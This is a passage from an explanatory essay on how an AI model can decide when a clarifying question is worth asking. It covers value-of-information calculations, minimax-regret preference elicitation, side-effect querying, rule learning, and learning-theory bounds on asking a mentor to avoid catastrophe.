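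### Errors in the estimates

In practice, the probabilities in the calculation come from a language model, which may be badly calibrated. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diagnoses. They checked only each model's top guess, but the decision about the guest's lunch depends on a possibility with a 1% chance.

The rule can work even when the assistant's estimate of a probability is wrong. If the true chance of an allergy is 1% and the kitchen can't leave the nuts out, the assistant will still ask as long as its estimate is above 0.01%, so the estimate can be almost 100 times too low. But if the estimate is 0.005%, the assistant expects a regret of only 0.25 minutes from serving the nuts, so it serves them without asking, and the true expected regret is 50 minutes. The opposite error, asking when there is almost no chance of an allergy,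 wastes only half a minute. If the assistant's model leaves out allergies altogether, the calculation gives it no reason to ask about them.

When an assistant chooses among several questions, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose it considers five questions that are each worth 0.2 minutes, and its estimates are right on average but typically off by about 0.3 minutes. The highest of the five estimates will average about 0.55 minutes, which is more than the penalty for asking, so the assistant will often ask a question that isn't worth asking. This may be part of the reason Dong and colleagues' method asked too much when the penalty for asking was high.

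### Questions that are useful only together

Both methods compare acting now with asking a single question and then acting, so they can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with another.

Suppose the assistant could buy a cake instead of fruit. If all the guests eat both eggs and gluten, the cake saves the person 10 minutes of chopping. Otherwise someone goes without dessert, which counts as a loss of 20 minutes. The assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone eats eggs and, independently, a 50% chance that everyone eats gluten. Buying the cake is a bad idea at this point, since its expected value is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 20 = −12.5 minutes.

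If the assistant asks about eggs and hears that everyone eats them, the cake is still worth only 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 minutes, so it buys fruit whatever the answer. The same is true of gluten, so neither question is worth anything on its own. But if the assistant is prepared to ask both, it will buy the cake a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 2.5 minutes. Asking takes 0.75 minutes on average, because it can skip the gluten question if someone doesn't eat eggs. An assistant that looks only one question ahead will ask neither and miss a net gain of 1.75 minutes.

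Looking further ahead solves the problem in principle, but the number of outcomes the assistant has to consider grows quickly. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, there are 10 outcomes for one question, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are short-sighted and leave better ones to future work.

The calculation also undervalues a question if it counts only the current decision. Asking about seeds was worth 0.2 minutes for a single purchase. If the answer will hold for the next three purchases, asking is worth 0.6 minutes, and the assistant should ask.

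### The circularity objection

The calculation for the guest's lunch used regrets of 5,000, 20 and 0.3 minutes for a medical emergency, a missed lunch and a dull dish. These numbers describe how much the person would mind each outcome, but the assistant was considering a question because it didn't know what the person wanted. It therefore seems to lack the knowledge it needs to calculate what the answer is worth, and if it had that knowledge, it would seem not to need the answer. It could ask the person for the numbers, but then it would have to decide whether those questions were worth asking.

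The experiments don't resolve this objection, because their designers supplied most of the values. Dong and colleagues decided that a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal. In the household test, every preference counted equally and the researchers set the penalty for asking a question. Tsvilodub and colleagues also had to assume a scale of utilities, and note that there is "no obvious common currency" for comparing a long-winded answer with a broken door.

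The objection is partly mistaken, because knowing how bad an error would be is different from knowing which action would be an error. A waiter who asks about allergies knows that a reaction is serious but not whether this customer has an allergy. The assistant can likewise judge the stakes from general knowledge and still need the person to tell it about the guest.

If the assistant is also unsure about the stakes, it can use an average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the wrong grapes would cause a regret of 0.5 minutes and a 10% chance that they would cause a regret of 10 minutes, whichever kind the person wants. The average is 1.45 minutes. With a 40% chance of choosing wrongly, the question is now worth 0.58 minutes, slightly more than the burden of asking it. So the calculation needs only estimates of what the person values, not certainty, though the assistant must have some basis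 for those estimates.

Very rough estimates are often enough. If the kitchen can't leave the nuts out, the question is worth asking as long as an allergic reaction is worse than losing 50 minutes and a missed lunch is worse than losing about half a minute. Almost everyone would agree with both, so the assistant doesn't need to know whether a reaction is as bad as losing 5,000 minutes or 500,000. With a 60/40 guess about the grapes, it can skip the question if it knows that getting the wrong kind is less bad than losing 1.25 minutes.

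An even simpler check works when one of the available actions is nearly harmless. A question can't be worth more than the expected regret of any action the assistant could take without asking. If the expected regret of leaving the nuts out is at most 0.3 minutes, a question that takes half a minute isn't worth asking, and the assistant doesn't need to estimate how likely or serious an allergy is.

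Such bounds can come from ordinary knowledge of what people care about, which is how a new employee knows to walk around a vase without asking. They can fail for several reasons.

One problem is that the bounds may be too wide. If the chance of a harm is between one in a million and one in a thousand, and the harm would be as bad as losing between 1,000 and 1,000,000 minutes, then preventing it is worth between 0.001 and 1,000 minutes. If asking takes half a minute, the bounds don't settle whether to ask, because half a minute is well inside that range.

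More seriously, a bound may hold for most people but not for this person. If a walnut salad is a grandmother's recipe, leaving out the walnuts might ruin the occasion. Someone who would never cross a picket line may care far more about where the grapes come from than about whether they have seeds. The assistant most needs to ask in cases like these, but it can't recognize them by calculating from what people usually want. The circularity objection is strongest here, because the assistant would need the person's answer to know that the question was worth asking.

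The remaining difficulty is measuring different burdens on a common scale. A minute of attention is easy to compare with a minute spent picking out seeds, but harder to compare with a loss of privacy. An assistant might avoid a 30-second question about a guest's health by reading through the person's old messages, and some people would consider that worse than being asked.

Even when everything has been assigned a value, the question the assistant ranks first can depend on how it measures the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two standard measures, the gain in expected utility and the most that someone would pay for the information. Across different decisions, the two are guaranteed to give the same ranking only if utility is linear, so that a 1% chance of losing 5,000 minutes is exactly as bad as losing 50 minutes for certain. In one example,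 two departments of a company are equally risk-averse. At some levels of risk aversion, one department's information adds more expected utility, but the company should pay more for the other's. The paper advises against comparing expected utility across departments when risk matters, and the same advice would apply to an assistant comparing questions from different errands.

When the bounds on a single decision are too wide to settle the matter, asking is usually sensible, because an unnecessary question wastes half a minute and failing to ask a necessary one could waste hours. But asking about 100 such decisions a day takes 50 minutes, and the bounds alone give the assistant no reason to skip any of them.

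## Choosing questions whose answers settle many cases

An assistant with 100 doubtful decisions a day may need fewer than 100 answers. It can skip any question whose answer wouldn't change what it is about to do, though doing this safely requires an accurate picture of the plans it might follow. It can also ask for a rule, such as "always seedless unless I say otherwise", and apply it to a whole class of cases, as long as the person's preferences mostly fit a rule.

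### Asking only about what could change the plan

Suppose the assistant knows only a lower and an upper bound on how much the person values each kind of fruit, measured in minutes of the person's time. Seedless grapes are worth between 6 and 10 minutes, seeded grapes between 3 and 12, and melon between 1 and 5.

If it buys seedless grapes, the worst case is that they are worth only 6 minutes and the seeded ones would have been worth 12, a regret of 6. The worst-case regret is 7 (10 − 3) for seeded grapes and 11 (12 − 1) for melon. Under the policy decision theorists call *minimax regret*, it chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is the seedless grapes.

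The assistant can use the same calculation to choose a question. The regret of 6 arises because seeded grapes might be worth a lot and seedless ones fairly little. Seeded grapes have the wider range, so the assistant asks whether they are worth at least 7.5 minutes, the midpoint of that range. If the answer is no, the worst-case regret of buying seedless falls to 1.5. If it is yes, seeded grapes become the better choice, with a worst-case regret of 2.5.

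Suppose the person says no, and says no again when the assistant asks about 5.25 minutes. Seedless grapes are now certainly the best choice, because even at 6 minutes they beat anything else in the shop. The assistant still doesn't know whether they are worth 6 minutes or 10. It also never asked about melon, which couldn't have won at any value within its bounds.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this idea to plans with many steps. A *Markov decision process* is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In their version, the program knows everything except the rewards, for which it has only bounds. Let $f(s,a)$ measure how often a plan takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting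 for less. The plan's maximum regret is then

$$\max_{r \in R}\; \max_{g}\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\bigl(g(s,a) - f(s,a)\bigr)$$

where $R$ contains all the rewards that fit the bounds and $g$ is any rival plan. The program finds the plan with the smallest maximum regret, along with the rival that causes that regret. For each pair of a state and an action, it multiplies the gap between the bounds by how often either plan uses the pair. It then asks about the pair with the highest product, in the form "Is this reward at least $b$?", with $b$ halfway between the bounds. A pair that neither plan uses scores zero.

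This method needs bounds but not the probabilities that the value-of-information calculation requires. It also guarantees that no other plan can beat the chosen one by more than the maximum regret. If that is 0.4 minutes, a question that takes half a minute can't be worth asking. But the method gives remote possibilities as much weight as likely ones, so if the bounds are wide, it may lead the assistant to ask about values that hardly anyone would hold.

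### How many questions this saved

Regan and Boutilier ran two tests, both with simulated answers that were always correct. The first used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards (10 states times 5 actions). On average, the program found a plan and proved it optimal after fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per reward. It had a near-optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove how good that plan was.

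They also counted the questions about each of 1,000 state-action pairs, apparently the 50 pairs from each of the 20 problems combined. The program never asked about most of them and asked up to eight questions about a few. The figure of 100 questions therefore applies to one problem with 50 pairs, not to all 1,000.

The program removed all the regret without learning much about the rewards. When it finished, the gaps between the bounds still added up to 67.8% of their original total. A method that always asked about the widest gap brought this down to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly.

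The second test divided computing resources between two servers and had 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the pairs. A version that prepared for the lowest possible reward, instead of the highest possible regret, asked about 68% of them. Regan and Boutilier attribute the small number of questions per pair to the extra structure in this problem, such as a server never doing worse with more resources.

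A person might find "Is this reward at least 7.5?" difficult to answer. Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing it as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, but they didn't test this with people. A wrong answer would also be a serious problem, because it puts the true value outside the bounds, and later questions only narrow the bounds further. Regan and Boutilier leave the handling of unreliable answers to future work.

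### Side effects worth asking about

A plan can also go wrong by changing things the person never mentioned. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies which of these changes an assistant should ask about.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. The other routes go through a closed door, and the robot could shorten them by moving one of two boxes. A third box and another closed door are elsewhere in the building. The robot treats everything as off limits until the person gives permission.

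To find the relevant questions, the robot first plans as if it could change anything. The best plan dirties the carpet, so the robot adds the carpet to its list. It then plans again with the carpet off limits. This plan moves a box and opens a door, so it adds both to the list. It continues until no new items appear. The final list contains the carpet, one door and two boxes. The best plan never changes the remaining door or box under any combination of permissions, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. The four items allow 16 combinations of permissions, but the robot has to work out only five plans because the plans for the other combinations would repeat one of these.

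Whether one answer matters can also depend on another. For example, the boxes matter only if the robot may open the door. If the robot can ask just once, about a limited number of items, Zhang and colleagues choose the set with the smallest maximum regret compared with any other set of that size. They tested this on 1,500 simulated grids with ten carpets in random places. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and scaled much better. A simpler method that added one item at a time did about as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets, but did worse when it had to pick several from a long list.

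In a variation, the person might allow the robot to open the door only if the robot closes it afterwards. The algorithm then uses its second question to ask about the carpet rather than whether the door can stay open, because closing the door takes only one extra step and permission to leave it open is worth very little. The kitchen that can leave out the nuts is a similar case.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot already knows one safe plan and that permission for one item reveals nothing about the others. Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), drops the first assumption. The robot asks about side effects until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, using as few questions as possible.

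Neither method can ask about a side effect that is missing from the robot's model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because the agent's model doesn't cover this effect.

### Leaving a question until it matters

Regan and Boutilier's program finishes asking before it acts. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah et al., 2020) contrasts this with assistance, in which a single policy both learns what the person wants and carries out the task, as in the assistance game. The assistant can plan on getting an answer later, so it can start with work that is useful whatever the answer is.

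On the fruit errand, the assistant could first buy the cream, which the salad needs with either kind of grape. It may then find that the shop has only seedless grapes. If the shop stocks both kinds on 40% of days, waiting makes the question unnecessary on the other 60%. An answer to one question can also make others pointless. If the person says "forget the grapes, get melon", the assistant no longer needs to ask about seeds, price or colour.

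The assistant has to avoid steps that commit it to one answer, such as going to a shop that sells only seeded grapes, and it shouldn't wait if the person is about to be out of reach.

### Cases, features and rules

All of these methods reduce the number of questions the assistant asks within one task. Unless it can reuse the answers, it will have many of the same doubts in the next task. How widely an answer can be reused depends on what the question was about.

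"Would you like this bag of grapes for today's salad?" asks about a single *case*. It is concrete and easy to answer, but the answer settles only one purchase for certain. "Do you mind seeds?" asks about a *feature*, and the answer covers every purchase involving seeds, if seeds matter about equally in each. "Which fruit should I buy when you don't specify?" asks for a *rule*. The answer can cover years of shopping, but the person has to imagine the cases and remember the exceptions.

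Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared similar kinds of questions in an experiment with 388 people. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new examples. Some people judged cases that GPT-4 made up. Others answered yes/no questions, such as whether they enjoyed articles about health, or open-ended ones, such as what their hobbies were and why. The remaining participants weren't questioned and instead wrote a description of their preferences or, in one of the experiment's three tasks, judged existing examples.

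In three tasks, the model had to predict which of 16 articles a person would want to read, in which of 28 situations they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 strings they thought looked like valid email addresses. Li and colleagues scored the model on how much probability it gave to each person's real answers, with extra credit for learning quickly. They limited the time people spent rather than the number of questions.

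Open-ended questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about equally good ones for stealing bread. In the article and bread tasks, all three kinds of questions improved on knowing nothing about the person. For email addresses, only questions about made-up cases gave a statistically significant improvement. That difference may be due to chance, since each kind of question had only about 20 participants in that task. It may also be that people can tell a particular address looks wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks.

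People found answering the questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and judging cases or answering yes or no was especially easy. The questions also don't seem to have changed people's views much, since people who answered them and people who only wrote a description later gave similar answers overall, though this comparison between groups could miss individual changes that cancelled out. Most of the benefit came early, and Li and colleagues suggest that asking more questions may not be worthwhile after a certain point.

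### Turning answers into written rules

Li and colleagues' model kept the conversation and reread it before each prediction. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) proposes CLIPR, a method that turns the conversation into a short list of rules. CLIPR uses sample tasks to find what the person might care about, such as whether drinks are hot or cold, and asks only about points the conversation hasn't settled.

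CLIPR was tested on choosing between suitable actions in a kitchen, putting household objects away, and fetching items such as a particular soda. It could ask up to ten questions in each task. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the user's preferences, averaged over four language models.

| Method | Kitchen | Tidying | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
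| Li and colleagues' open-ended questions | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| Learning from corrections after each choice | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

CLIPR did best on all three, although more than half of its tidying choices were still wrong. The users were simulated, and Hyk and Saisubramanian determined the right choices from a fixed profile with consistent preferences, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite. Such consistency probably favours a method that writes rules. People whose preferences change with mood or occasion would be harder to summarize.

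CLIPR was also tested in a study with 30 people, using up to five initial questions about kitchen preferences. On tasks like the samples, CLIPR made the preferred choice 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the open-ended questions. On less familiar tasks, the figures were 87.3% and 85.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that the written rules represented their preferences accurately.

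Some detail can still get lost. In one of the published conversations, a participant says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR writes a rule against caffeinated drinks after lunch. For someone who eats at noon, the rule excludes coffee for two hours when they would be happy to drink it. A written rule at least gives the person a chance to notice the mistake.

If CLIPR's recent accuracy falls unusually far below its average, it can ask another question and propose a change to its rules. It adopts the change only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions it has already checked. When simulated users deliberately gave misleading answers, this test rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes. The checking also takes the person's attention, because they have to accept or correct each decision. Hyk and Saisubramanian report a reduction of up to 96% in calls to the language model, not in questions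 to the person.

### Aiming questions at what earlier teaching missed

An assistant may already know a lot about some features and little about others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied this with robot arms that learn from demonstrations. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee might consistently keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people.

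The method keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the laptop, discards the misleading evidence about people, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, don't matter. The robot then shows two possible movements at a time and asks which is better. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about distance from people, so its questions are mainly about that.

In simulation, the resulting behaviour scored 13.0% higher than with a standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the 20 set-ups. Merker and colleagues also had 12 people answer ten questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks. The robot learned more when it used this method and when it told people which feature to focus on, and the two together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The researchers gave the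 participants their goals, and the robot had correct information about which feature was unclear.

However, in simulations with one unclear feature, focused answers helped only at first, and the robot's performance then declined as the questions continued. The answers showed which way of handling the unclear feature was better, but not how to balance it against everything else, and the robot began to give that feature too much weight. An assistant that asks "Ignoring the price, seeded or seedless?" will have the same problem if the seedless grapes cost twice as much. It also needs to ask some questions about whole cases, where the person has to trade one feature against another.

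### Asking about results instead of decisions

A question can be even more general than one about a rule. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) studied how people think donor hearts should be allocated. Earlier studies often asked people which of two patients should come first, but Zilberstein and colleagues asked them to compare overall policy results, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants, and fairness. A computer then searched for the policy that would best achieve the results people preferred.

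This took about 40 comparisons per person. By the participants' combined preferences, the new policy achieved 95% of the value of the best possible allocation in hindsight, while the current US policy achieved 66%. The method assumes that each result has a fixed weight. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, the information needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, much as it does in the auction theorem. They also gave language models the participants' written explanations, but the models didn't predict people's choices any better than the fixed weights did.

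The 95% figure doesn't measure whether people would accept each decision the policy makes. Someone might approve of its overall results and still object to how it treats a particular patient. On the fruit errand, the instruction "keep the guests happy and don't waste my time" covers nearly everything, but the assistant still has to work out which grapes to buy.

### How broad a rule should be

Suppose a person buys grapes every week. If the assistant asks "seeded or seedless?" each time and each answer takes half a minute, the person spends 26 minutes a year answering. Agreeing on "always seedless unless I say otherwise" takes perhaps a minute and replaces all 52 questions.

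In October, the person decides to grow a vine from seed and asks the assistant to get some grapes. The assistant follows the rule and brings back seedless ones, which are useless for planting. The person could have prevented this by asking for grapes with seeds, but only if they had remembered the rule they agreed to in March. A rule like this lets the assistant ask fewer questions, but the person has to remember it.

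A broader rule covers more purchases but usually has more exceptions. The table compares three rules using invented figures. In this example, the assistant guesses when it has no rule and causes 0.2 minutes of regret per purchase, as it did with the grapes earlier. Each exception to a rule causes one minute of regret.

| Rule | Purchases a year | Exceptions | Regret from guessing (minutes) | Regret from the rule (minutes) | Minutes saved |
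|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedless grapes | 50 | 2% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Seedless fruit of every kind | 150 | 6% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| No fresh food that needs preparing | 400 | 25% | 80 | 100 | −20 |

The rule about seedless fruit does best here. The broadest rule does worse than guessing because it also rules out the pineapple for a party and the vegetables for a soup. With these figures, a rule is worthwhile if fewer than 20% of the cases are exceptions.

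The seriousness of the exceptions matters as much as their number. If the single exception to the grape rule is the planting trip, and the person has to spend 20 minutes going back to the shop, the rule makes them lose 10 minutes over the year instead of saving 9. For exceptions this serious, the break-even point falls from 20% to 1%.

The person could add "except for planting", then more exceptions for a recipe that calls for seeded grapes or a guest who prefers them. Each exception makes the rule more accurate but takes more thought, and listing them all would require the exhaustive interview again. Recording the reason for the rule may be easier. If the assistant has stored "seedless, because picking out seeds is a nuisance", it can tell that the reason doesn't apply to grapes for planting, though it still has to know what the grapes are for.

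The assistant can also repair a rule after it fails. After the failed planting, CLIPR's test on past decisions would reject "always buy seeded grapes", because that rule would have been wrong in nearly all the other weeks. It would accept "buy seeded grapes for planting". But CLIPR uses the number of mistakes to determine when to look for a problem, so a wasted trip to the shop counts the same as slightly inconvenient grapes in a salad. Weighting each mistake by its regret would let one serious failure prompt a question about exceptions, while several trivial ones could pass without interrupting anyone.

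## How far learning can reduce the need to ask

An assistant that repairs its rules after each failure should need to ask fewer questions over time. Learning theorists have worked out how far learning can reduce the need to ask when some mistakes are too serious to learn from. Their results are encouraging if the person's choices follow a regular enough pattern and the assistant can recognize an unfamiliar case. Both conditions are hard to meet for an assistant that runs every kind of errand.

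### When one mistake is too many

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees improve by trial and error, which is fine when mistakes can be repaired but not when one could cause a fatal allergic reaction. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask instead. At each of $T$ steps, the learner sees an input (a description of the current case) and either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as harm from a serious medical error.

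The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these payoffs, so small risks compound. A learner that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, not against the best available action:

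$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the payoff, $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ is the learner's action and $\pi^m(x_t)$ is the mentor's. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the learner with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. A learner with a careless mentor can therefore have no regret and still cause a catastrophe. The mentor's policy also stays fixed, which excludes people whose preferences change.

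The assistant can learn only by asking. It never sees its payoffs, because nobody can observe a risk directly. If a guest eats the walnut salad without harm, the assistant doesn't find out whether the chance of a reaction was zero or one in a hundred.

In ordinary learning theory, a learner does well if its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by that standard, even if every mistake puts a guest in hospital. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret over all $T$ steps to shrink towards zero as $T$ grows. This is possible because the learner knows $T$ in advance and can be more careful from the start when $T$ is larger.

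### Borrowing answers from similar cases

Real cases hardly ever repeat exactly, so a learner has to reuse answers in cases that are merely similar. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that following the mentor's answer from a similar case is almost as safe as following the mentor's answer for the present one. They describe each case by $n$ numbers and assume that some constant $L$ satisfies, for any two cases $x$ and $x'$,

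$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the learner reuses the answer for $x'$ when it faces $x$. The right side is $L$ times the distance between the two cases. Suppose $L$ is 0.1 and the assistant has already asked about a lunch for eight guests. If a lunch for nine is at a distance of 0.02, reusing the answer changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

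### Why similarity alone is not enough

Even with this assumption, no method works for every mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor falls to zero as $T$ grows, the worst-case regret tends to 1. This means the mentor may be certain to avoid catastrophe while the learner is almost certain to cause one.

Their proof uses random points between 0 and 1 as inputs, with two possible actions. It divides this interval into $f$ equal sections and picks the right action for each section independently at random. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the ends of the section but dips to $1 - L/(2f)$ in the middle. The slope is never steeper than $L$, so local generalization holds. But because both actions are equally safe at the borders, the right action can switch from one section to the next, and an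 answer in one section doesn't help predict the right action in any other.

If the learner has far fewer queries than there are sections, it never asks about most sections. It can only guess in those sections, and on average half its guesses are wrong. Suppose $L$ is 1 and the learner makes 1,000 queries in a million steps, with 30,000 sections. At least 29,000 sections never get a query, so the learner guesses wrong about 483,000 times. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 120,000, but together they leave about a 2% chance of avoiding one.

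The number of sections has to be neither too small nor too large. With 1,000 sections, the learner could ask about every one. With a million, a wrong guess would carry so little risk that the learner would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore makes the number of sections grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than $T$.

The proof constructs a new worst case for each $T$. If a person's preferences had exactly 30,000 sections, the learner could ask one question in each and never need to ask again. Real preferences may be much more regular than that, in which case the theorem is no obstacle.

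### When the questions can become rare

The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. There are two standard measures of simplicity for classes of policies that choose between two actions. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent picking inputs one at a time can force on even the best learner.

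Suppose the mentor cuts up all grapes above a certain size for the toddlers. The VC dimension of such rules is 1, because no size limit would have the mentor cut up a small grape but leave a larger one whole. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can keep presenting grapes of sizes the learner is still unsure about. In the construction with 30,000 sections, any pattern is possible, so the VC dimension is 30,000.

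Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner that knows the class of policies in advance can drive both its regret and its query rate to zero if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. For such a learner, a finite VC dimension is also enough if no opponent can concentrate the inputs in a narrow range.

Their algorithm combines a best guess with a check for unfamiliar inputs. It guesses using a version of Hedge, a standard method that gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It occasionally queries the mentor at random and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. This limits how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do.

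Before taking an action, the learner searches its recorded answers for the most similar case in which the mentor chose that action. If no case is close enough, it asks. For example, an assistant about to serve walnuts would look for the most similar lunch at which the mentor served them. By local generalization, a mistake that gets past this check can add only a small risk.

Without the check, Hedge would make few mistakes, but a single one could be fatal. Without Hedge, every mistake would carry a small risk, but there might be a million of them. Let $\varepsilon$ be a setting that makes the learner more careful as it gets smaller. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes at most about $T\varepsilon$ mistakes, and it borrows answers only from within a distance of $\varepsilon^{1/n}$. The total regret is therefore at most about $LT\varepsilon^{1+1/n}$. Plaut and colleagues set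 $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$, which makes the bound on regret fall as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ while the number of queries grows no faster than

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

### How slowly the questions become rare

The exponent is always below 1, so the share of steps with a query falls to zero, but the exponent gets very close to 1 as $n$ grows. An assistant that makes 2,000 decisions a day takes 500 days to make a million. The table gives the bounds for that period, again without constants and logarithms.

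| Numbers describing each case ($n$) | Queries | Queries a day | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 200 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 502 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 1,067 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 1,439 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 1,932 | 0.93 |

If each answer takes 20 seconds, answering 200 questions a day takes 67 minutes and answering 1,439 takes eight hours. Even then, the bound for ten features allows a regret of 0.52, which is a weak guarantee because regret can't exceed 1. The bound on queries would take $10^{42}$ steps to fall to one query every ten steps.

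These figures are upper bounds. The proof guarantees that the number of queries grows no faster than this for any mentor in the class, but a particular learner may need far fewer, for instance if its cases are mostly alike. The bounds also leave out constants, which could raise or lower them. The table therefore shows how slowly the guarantee improves, but it doesn't predict how many questions a real assistant would ask.

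The learner also starts with no knowledge, whereas an assistant that has read that nuts can be dangerous for toddlers doesn't need to learn this from a mentor.

### When actions change what comes next

In the model above, the learner and the mentor face the same series of inputs, and the only aim is to avoid catastrophe. But an assistant's actions affect which cases it faces later, and it also has to complete its task, such as shopping. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to Markov decision processes in which some actions make some states permanently unreachable and nobody resets the learner after a mistake.

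A choice between two untried actions shows why learning can't always replace asking. One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the learner can't tell which is which. It may miss the good outcome if it avoids both, and it may never get a second chance if it tries one, so it has to ask.

Plaut and colleagues measure regret by running the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting point and comparing their total reward. This is usefully stricter than the standard in some earlier research, which judges a learner only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. Under the earlier standard, an assistant that deletes all but two of the photographs in a folder has done well if it then organizes those two carefully. Under the stricter one, its regret includes the lost photographs, because the mentor still has them in its own run.

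Under the same kinds of assumptions as before, they prove that a learner can bring both its average regret per step and its query rate to zero. The proof splits the regret into a part from being in worse situations than the mentor and a part from acting worse than the mentor would in the learner's situations. A learner that avoids catastrophe well enough also stays close to the range of situations the mentor would have reached, which limits the first part of the regret.

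The number of queries now grows no faster than $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 queries when $n$ is 1 and 534,000 when $n$ is 10. The same paper also gives this bound for the original problem of avoiding catastrophe, so the 2024 bound was higher than necessary. With the lower query bound, however, the regret bound for that problem falls slightly more slowly, as $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/3}$ when $n$ is 1.

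Plaut and colleagues describe the new bounds as "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. They attribute this to the number of queries needed to cover a space with many dimensions. If ten evenly spaced cases cover a line, covering ten dimensions at the same spacing takes ten billion. They expect that giving the learner examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of queries. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it relies on perfectly measuring the distance between situations.

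### Cases that only look alike

Suppose the assistant describes fruit purchases by the kind of fruit, the price, the shop and the number of people, and has bought seedless grapes for 50 salads. When the person wants grapes for planting, the description may exactly match one of the salad purchases. The distance between the two is then zero, so the familiarity check passes and the assistant buys seedless grapes without asking.

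Local generalization fails here for any $L$. The distance between the two cases is zero, so the right side of the inequality is zero and borrowing the answer should be exactly as good as asking, but the borrowed answer is useless for planting. Adding each purchase's purpose to its description would separate the two cases and allow the inequality to hold again.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar example from medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps just above 3 mm, a description that treats size as a single number puts the two spots too close together, and a better one would separate them. The learner doesn't need the full description, only the distance from each new case to the recorded ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

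Each extra number an assistant records about a purchase raises the bound on queries, from 100,000 to 251,000 in the table when $n$ goes from 1 to 2. If it tries to be safe by recording everything it can, including the colour of the carrots and the name of the cashier, almost every case will look unfamiliar and it will keep asking. But it won't ask when it should if it leaves out something relevant, such as the purpose of the grapes.

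### Why the assistant sees no reason to ask

*Unawareness* means the assistant has no representation of a feature that matters to the person. It differs from uncertainty because an uncertain assistant can at least compare the possibilities.

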